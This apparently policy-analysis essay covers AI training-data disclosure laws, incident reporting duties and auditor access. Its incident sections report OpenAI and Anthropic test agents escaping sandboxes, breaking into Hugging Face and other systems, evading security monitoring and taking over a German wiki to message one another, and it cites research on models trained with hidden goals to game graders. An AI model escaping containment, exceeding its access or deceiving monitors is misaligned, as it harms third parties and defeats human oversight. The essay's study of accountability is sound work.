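*0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%*

The developer has therefore almost certainly copied some of her work, about three drawings on average. But the chance for any particular drawing is only 5%, and she cannot tell which ones were copied. This would be a serious problem in a US copyright case, where she has to identify the works and normally needs to have registered them before suing. The summary would not give her the 5% figure either.

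The EU template would require a developer that scraped 5 million domains to list 500,000 of them. If an illustrator posts only on her own small website and it isn't on the list, the developer could still have scraped it as one of the other 4.5 million. It could also have scraped her drawings from a site she has never visited, where someone reposted them.

A summary can still narrow an artist's search. If the developer stopped collecting data in 2024, it can't have used a drawing she first published in 2025. If the summary names a public dataset, she may be able to download it and look for her work. Otherwise, she can use the summary to decide which datasets to ask for in discovery.

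California legislators have considered going further with AB 412, which would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that the necessary information often does not exist. This is a strong objection to requiring a complete list. Copyright arises without registration, so no register covers every work, and a scraped page rarely shows who owns everything on it.

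But developers could check whether their data contains a particular work without knowing who owns everything in it. An author could submit her book, and the developer could search the data for matching passages. This would still cost money and miss altered copies, but the author would supply the ownership information that the developer lacks. The searches in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI work in much the same way, except that the publishers had to sue first.

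*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows that parties can sometimes list the works involved. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note. The settlement provided about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The parties could list the books partly because the pirate libraries had catalogues, which most scraped web pages lack.

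Lists compiled during a lawsuit may also be incomplete. In September 2026 a federal judge in California doubted that Meta had used only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, and called the idea "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge could question Meta's lawyers about the number, an option that readers of a public summary don't have.

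### When provenance matters

Training-data provenance matters most when taking or using the data is itself the wrong. Copyright is the clearest example. In *Bartz*, even the source of the copies mattered, because Anthropic had a defence for training on books but not for keeping pirated ones. Provenance can matter in privacy claims too. A patient whose posts on a medical forum end up in a training dataset needs to know whether the developer scraped them, bought them or got them from a leak, because each source raises different questions about whether the processing was lawful.

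Provenance can also help explain errors and bias, such as those that incomplete records caused in Idaho's budget tool. An applicant alleging disparate impact in hiring can often make her initial case from the scores alone. She would need the provenance more if the employer defended the scores as a fair measure of ability, or if she wanted a court to order a lasting correction.

For many other harms, it hardly matters where the training data came from. Brandt needs to know where her €1,840 went, not which web pages the model was trained on. In the Tesla case, the jury needed to know what the car detected before it drove through the junction. A gap in the training data may have made the software worse at recognising junctions, but an injured passenger or bystander would not have to trace the fault back that far to show that the car failed.

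### Trade secrets, security and compelled speech

Developers object that disclosure would help their rivals. xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that forced disclosure takes its property without compensation, and that competitors could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources.

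CAIDP, which campaigns for the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy for data it got from other people. That objection is incomplete, because a selection of public material can be a trade secret even if no single item in it is. But the valuable part is probably which sources a developer chose and in what proportions. A rival learns very little from knowing that a dataset includes one illustrator's drawings, so answering individual owners confidentially would protect developers better than publishing a list.

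Security is a reasonable objection to publishing some details. An attacker who knew that a model learned from a few obscure websites could plant false or malicious text on them. Few of the broad categories in current summaries would help such an attacker. Regulators can receive the details in confidence, as they do under Article 53, and then check the developer's account, although the illustrator still doesn't get her answer.

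The objection that could do the most damage to transparency laws is that they compel speech. xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. Besides its trade-secret claim, it argued that the law violates the First Amendment and is unconstitutionally vague. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop California from enforcing the law against it during the case.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help consumers choose between products. California therefore had to show that the law directly advanced a substantial public interest and was no more extensive than necessary. Bernal thought the 12 topics made the duty clear enough. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the ruling as a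 significant early setback for xAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

Bernal found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, but not that it was likely to win. He did not rule that the law was constitutional, and he left open whether high-level summaries help consumers.

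xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to block the law temporarily, and until it does, xAI must comply.

The two sides disagree most about how strictly the court should examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page on its brief supporting the law, argues for a relaxed standard for accurate information about commercial products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger another California law and laws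 in New York and Illinois. A lawyer who filed a brief supporting California expects the state to win.

A win for California might still not help rights holders much. The state defends the summaries as information for people choosing an AI product, and those people have little use for a list of millions of works. If legislators later required such a list, they would probably need a different justification, such as enforcing copyright, and would have to show that a less burdensome rule would not work.

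### General documents and individual events

General documentation of a model usually can't replace a record of what it did in a particular case. Suppose a model card states that hiring software misreads 2% of CVs. If the software reads 50,000 CVs, it will misread about 1,000, but the card doesn't identify the applicants affected. The employer could also cite the 98% success rate to argue that the software probably read a particular applicant's CV correctly.

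More specific documentation gives her a better argument. If the card also reported that the software misreads 60% of two-column CVs, and hers had two columns, then the software more likely than not misread hers. That seems to meet the usual standard of proof in a civil case, but courts are often reluctant to find a company liable on statistics alone. Even if a court accepted the figure, she would have to show that the misreading kept her from getting the job. A log would show what the software read and what score it gave her.

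Model documentation can be enough when a claim is about the model in general. A regulator can use a model card to show that a developer released a model despite a known danger, and a customer can sue over false statements about a product's accuracy. Both still need to know that the document describes the system in question. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. They may therefore answer the same request differently, and a customer's own instructions and tools can also change the answer.

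In the June 2026 card, Anthropic disclosed that it had begun to limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at building frontier language models. The title of Willison's post suggests that users would not know when this happened. An engineer who got a poor answer could learn from the card that the restriction existed, but only Anthropic's records could show whether it had affected that answer.

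## Who has to be told when an AI system causes harm?

A developer whose AI system causes harm may have to tell a public authority, but neither the EU AI Act nor the new AI safety laws in California and New York require it to tell the injured party. This is a serious gap, because people must already suspect something before they make an access request or sue. Incident disclosure is the only information right that can reach people who suspect nothing, since it starts with an organisation that knows what went wrong.

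Several organisations needed such a report in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their AI agents could hack, and some of the agents got out of the test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both developers and one of the victims have since published accounts of who noticed first and who told whom.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, itself detected an intrusion into its systems. On 16 July, it announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible and that the company had told law enforcement. It had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions, but it still didn't know whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

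OpenAI later gave its side in a technical report. The two accounts produce this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff decide not to stop the test |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
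| 19 July | OpenAI receives another internal alert but sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face login credentials among its agents' files and contacts the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The companies traced the agents to OpenAI by comparing records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face had a log of what the agents had done, but it needed OpenAI's files to establish whose they were. Until OpenAI made contact, Hugging Face had nobody to sue or ask for evidence.

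OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the 19 July alert, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and told the public by then. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement.

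OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, but the public learned about it only from the technical report in late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It has disclosed that the agents used accounts on four other services and promised to notify the owners directly.

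### Victims who had noticed nothing

The organisations affected by Anthropic's models needed disclosure more than Hugging Face did. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July and eventually covered 141,006 test runs. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic sent notices to the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had reached only two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

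In the most serious incident, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. If the data was about people, those people may have needed to know too. Data breach laws often require a hacked organisation to warn the people whose data it held, but it can only do so if it has noticed the breach.

Some victims may be hard to identify. In another incident, code written by Claude ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, which was among the three organisations Anthropic contacted. Anthropic also told the public site that had hosted the code, but it did not say whether it had tried to trace the owners of the other 14.

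The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm may hold the decisive record and may not review it without an outside prompt. An announcement by OpenAI, a competitor, prompted Anthropic to review its records. If OpenAI had reported only to a regulator in confidence, Anthropic might not have looked when it did. The review also depended on Anthropic having kept its transcripts since April.

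A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference to these victims. Anthropic told them three days after finding the incidents, so for an organisation breached in April, immediate notice would have cut only three days from a delay of roughly three months. A duty to review the logs of dangerous tests soon after each run could have cut the delay much more.

### The German wiki

OpenAI was slower to disclose another incident. In the spring its agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and used it for about two months to message one another. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts and reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their report on 4 September.

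OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and acknowledged that it had not disclosed it publicly. It promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

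Like the plaintiffs in the Tesla case, the researchers had a record that the company did not control, so they did not need its cooperation.

### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission was discussing the intrusions with both companies by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, part of the Commission, judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

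*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg story that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It reportedly wants to know, among other things, whether the agents broke into any organisations based in the EU.

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act doesn't apply to this testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never intended to release.

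However, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The companies could reply that this means deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and that neither of them meant to test anything on a real organisation. The exemption is also harder to apply to models that customers can use. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the Hugging Face intrusion, in July, and Anthropic describes only one of its three models as internal. Whether the exemption covers these models depends largely on whether the tests took place before or after release.

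The Commission could also rely on Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger for models that later went on sale than for a prototype that never did.

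An exemption for research makes sense when an experiment affects only the company running it. But once its AI agents enter someone else's system, the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model was for sale.

### Four reporting duties

The AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and Article 73 applies to high-risk systems such as hiring software. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both cover developers of the most powerful models.

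| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No duty to publish |
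| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour warning, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised annual summary |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined as in SB 53 | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No duty to publish individual reports |

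Under all four rules, the company only has to tell an authority, so the injured party depends on the company or the authority to pass the information on. The rules also would not cover every failure that comes before the harm, such as OpenAI not alerting police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

Article 55's deadline is vague, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models makes it more precise. Signatories, including OpenAI, have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The wiki incident fits neither category well, since nobody has shown that anything was stolen or damaged. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, so outsiders can't judge whether the company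 complied.

Article 73 is potentially the most useful of the four for a rejected job applicant. Its definition of a serious incident includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. Suppose a hiring software company discovers that its product has unlawfully marked down 5,000 older applicants. The company would have to report this to a market surveillance authority, which would inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. Before reporting, the company could not alter the software in a way that might hide the cause. But Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the 5,000 applicants. Like the Act's other duties on hiring software, it does not apply until December 2027.

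Employers could easily notify each applicant, because they normally have applicants' email addresses. They could explain that software had scored the application, that the score may have been wrong, and how to ask for the record. An applicant who had suspected nothing could then make an access request or join a lawsuit. Without the notice, she benefits only if the authority acts for her or makes the report public.

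### Did the American laws cover Hugging Face?

It is not entirely clear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to disclose the intrusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it did not, because nobody was killed or injured, there was no catastrophe, and the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, analyse the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories don't apply because they require actual harm, such as bodily injury.

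The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. To fall within it, an incident must meet three conditions:

- **Deception.** The model used deceptive techniques against the developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports.
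- **Context.** The deception did not occur in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion that KQED describes probably doesn't apply.
- **Risk.** The incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the intrusion caused no physical injury and limited financial harm.

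The later finding makes a duty to report more likely than it seemed in July, but the duty might still not apply because of the condition on risk. The definition also requires a company to settle contested questions about deception and catastrophic risk before it has to report anything, although regulators need reports partly to answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures, even if nobody was hurt. A company could send a short notice first and the details later. They also want regulators to have the power to investigate, since the current laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

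### What public databases can show

Since official reports mostly stay with the authorities, outsiders rely on public databases of AI incidents. A claimant may discover in them that the same kind of system has harmed other people, which can help her lawyer argue that the developer should have foreseen the danger. She may also learn which company to ask for records.

But these databases depend heavily on what companies and journalists make public. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incidents monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement rather than of the intrusion. The summary states that no customer data was stolen. Five days earlier, Hugging Face was still checking whether any had been, and OpenAI later reported that an agent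 had copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI did not say whose dataset it was, so the summary may be right, but it was more definite than the evidence allowed.

Counting entries can mislead as well. The OECD's entry *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) also includes the attack on Hugging Face, so a tally of entries could count that intrusion twice. The entry is dated September, although the wiki takeover began in the spring.

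A database cannot show how often a system fails unless it also records how often people use the system. Usage figures are usually missing, but Anthropic's review gave the number of test runs. Six of the 141,006 led to unauthorised access, about one in 23,500. The rate applies only to those tests, which Anthropic ran without its usual safeguards, but nobody outside the company could have calculated even this rate from news reports.

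According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), reporting based on public data leaves out sensitive records that could explain an incident, such as an agent's reasoning and browser history. An investigator who has only a database entry may learn that an agent made an unauthorised purchase but not whether a malicious message misled it.

The databases can also make the companies that disclose the most look the most dangerous. KQED found that, among developers of the most advanced models, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. The others may have had none, not looked for them, or kept quiet about them. A mandatory reporting rule with a clear trigger would reduce this disadvantage for open companies, though regulators would still need a way to find incidents that companies miss or conceal.

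### Confidentiality and candour

Companies may become less candid if claimants can use their reports in court, because they would have reason to let lawyers write the reports and to leave out anything uncertain. Tim Laseter, quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), warns that rules that discourage voluntary reporting could leave government and industry less informed. Companies might also stop looking for problems through voluntary reviews like Anthropic's.

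Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the approach instructions in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The US aviation regulator then set up a confidential reporting programme and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

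NASA removes names from aviation safety reports and publishes what others can learn from them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. In return, the public learns about near misses that might otherwise have gone unreported. OpenAI's alert of 27 June was arguably such a near miss, and a warning to other developers might have led them to check their own test environments before anyone broke into Hugging Face.

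Confidential reporting has drawbacks. An injured passenger can't use an anonymous report to find out which airline made the mistake, and because pilots choose whether to report, the number of reports doesn't show how often mistakes occur. These drawbacks are acceptable in aviation because an independent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), also investigates serious accidents, examining the wreckage and recordings and publishing its findings. SB 53 keeps individual reports confidential without creating an equivalent investigator for AI.

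US law also bars the NTSB's accident reports, including their conclusions about the cause, as evidence in claims for damages, but it lets claimants use the investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's own analysis of what went wrong out of court while leaving logs, alerts and dates available. Hugging Face could still prove whose agents had entered its systems. But claimants would have to pay their own experts to establish the cause, which Hugging Face could afford much more easily than a rejected job applicant could.

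The EU offers companies less protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a company dealing with the AI Office, but it does not stop a claimant who obtains the report from relying on the facts in it.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked and what their agents did. Outsiders could then check a developer's account, but the records might also reveal victims' data or unfixed security weaknesses. Anthropic has withheld most of its transcripts for now to protect the organisations whose systems its models entered. A developer could avoid much of this risk by giving each victim the records that concern it, giving the regulator the full set, and publishing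 a summary for everyone else.

The objection about candour is most serious for notice to victims, because they are the most likely to sue. But they can also repair the damage, and a company that keeps quiet to avoid a claim is not being candid. Aviation treats near misses and accidents differently. A pilot can get protection for reporting an unintentional violation, but not for an accident.

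## How much access does an auditor need?

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. To learn whether hiring software marks down older applicants, she may only need to send it test applications. To find out whether a developer has understated a danger, she needs the developer's own records. Auditors often get less access than they need. This lack of access matters most to people who never learn that software was used to assess them, because an auditor can find a fault without a complaint from them.

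### Four levels of access

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question she can answer | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Model cards, system cards and policies | Did the developer report error rates for applicants over 40? | Whether the reported rates are right |
| Queries only | The system's outputs for inputs she chooses | Does a later graduation year raise an applicant's score? | How the system treats inputs she didn't try |
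| Internal workings | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it makes with them | Does a little extra training bring out a dangerous ability? | How customers use the model |
| The company's data and staff | Training data, code, logs, internal tests and interviews | Did the company know about a fault before release? | Anything the company didn't record or won't show her |

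*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines "black-box" access as the ability to query a system, "white-box" access as full use of its internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access as access to the company's data, code and documents. It treats a model card as a weak form of outside-the-box access.

An auditor cannot learn everything she needs from technical access alone. To find out whether recruiters read past the top of a hiring model's ranked list, she would need the employers' logs, because even a complete copy of the model would not show it. In Idaho, the plaintiffs' lawyers exposed the faulty budget tool through state records and testimony from state employees.

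### What queries miss

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models mostly had to work with queries. The paper's main objection is that nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose a model reveals someone's personal data on one input in a million. The chance that an auditor sends 100,000 random inputs and never sees it happen is:

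*0.999999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, or 90%*

An auditor who can see a model's internal workings can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure, and make those changes instead of guessing.

An auditor who can only query a system also can't tell which part of it produced a result. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. The difference matters when a developer offers the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Developers can also prepare a model for test questions they know in advance, as they could for the standard tests in Stewart's proposal.

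Marks and colleagues (2025) tested how access affects an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the known biases of the software that graded its answers, then asked four teams to discover this hidden goal. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. This supports Casper and colleagues, but a test with four teams and one model can't show how often query-only audits would fail, or whether the weights helped more than the training data did.

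*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries, but only as the minimum for a useful audit. Queries show how the actual system behaves, whereas a document may describe a different version. They also work on any kind of model and carry less risk of a leak. The two papers are compatible, since neither claims that queries are useless or always enough.

Some companies have become much more willing to give auditors access. Casper and colleagues note that in 2021 Google told EU legislators that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. In early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in giving METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models'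 raw reasoning. But the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, told the European Commission in April that outside evaluators can usually still only query models.

### New York's hiring law

New York City requires audits of hiring software but gives outsiders no reliable way to learn which employers use it. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* explains that Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, notify applicants, and let them ask for an alternative. They must also publish a summary of the audit. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

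The audit itself needs little access. The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it advances 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is:

*0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75*

US employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. An auditor can calculate the ratio from a spreadsheet of results without access to the software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules don't define what access an auditor should have. The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so the required audit would not test Derek Mobley's claim that Workday's software disadvantages applicants over 40.

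For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants for 13 (about 3%). The study could not show that the other 95%, for which students found no audit report, were breaking the law.

The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its tool meets this test and does not have to publish the decision. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such tool, uses one but believes its recruiters have enough say to fall outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

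This discretion also makes the published audits less informative. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer that got a bad result could have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not cover it.

A regulator can ask questions that a student can't, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did not do much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the department had found one. One company could account for several of the 17.

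According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

More inspections would help, but it would probably help more to change the law slightly so that every large employer had to state whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims to be exempt, why. A missing audit would then be easier to interpret. A false statement would also be much easier to prove than a misjudgment about how much weight a recruiter gave a score.

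### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic gave an outside auditor far more access than New York's rules require, but kept control of what the auditor could publish. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the auditor, METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This is a safety question because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can check them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

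The items METR says it received include measurements from several stages of training, the computing power spent on each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future one, according to its list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had access to the company's data and staff but could not query its newest models.

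Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but it reached that share by judgment rather than measurement.

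METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down.

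Deep access let METR catch something that no reader of Anthropic's public documents could have found. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa recounts that in the private version, the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

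### What can a reader verify?

Readers can check parts of METR's benchmark analysis, because anyone can test the models Anthropic has released. But Mowshowitz points out that with only those models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, and nobody outside Anthropic can test them. On the influence of AI and the possible bottlenecks, METR itself said readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

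METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. That is better than a report with undisclosed omissions, but it doesn't let anyone repeat the analysis.

The House of Commons committee on business and science has run into the same limit. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. That request is hard to refuse on the grounds Anthropic has given, because a committee reading the report in private does not speed up a rival unless the contents leak.

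Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it lacks independence, enough staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks have no power to remove those supervisors.

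METR's record counts against the charge that it simply approves what Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and vaguely worded staff survey. The point about authority is harder to answer, because an auditor who needs a company's permission for the next audit has a reason to be cautious about criticizing the company in this one, even if nobody mentions it.

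*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader case for publication. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote it independently, argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so auditors cannot simply check a company against a standard. She concludes that experts need to see the evidence and argue about it. METR's report supports her, since it says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. New York's ratio, by contrast, is simple division, so readers lose little by not seeing the spreadsheet if a competent auditor has the right one.

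### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission can examine a general-purpose model without the developer's permission. According to AI Tech Connect, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, and can request documents and information from their providers. It reportedly made such requests after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether a provider has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

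The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The Commission can ask for any of the following, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation:

- queries through the provider's interface
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it
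- everything that the provider's own employees can use.

This covers nearly all the access that Casper and colleagues wanted. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so that the company can't prepare for the test. But the provider's logs might be needed if a test went wrong, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests did, so the Commission would have to keep a careful log of its own.

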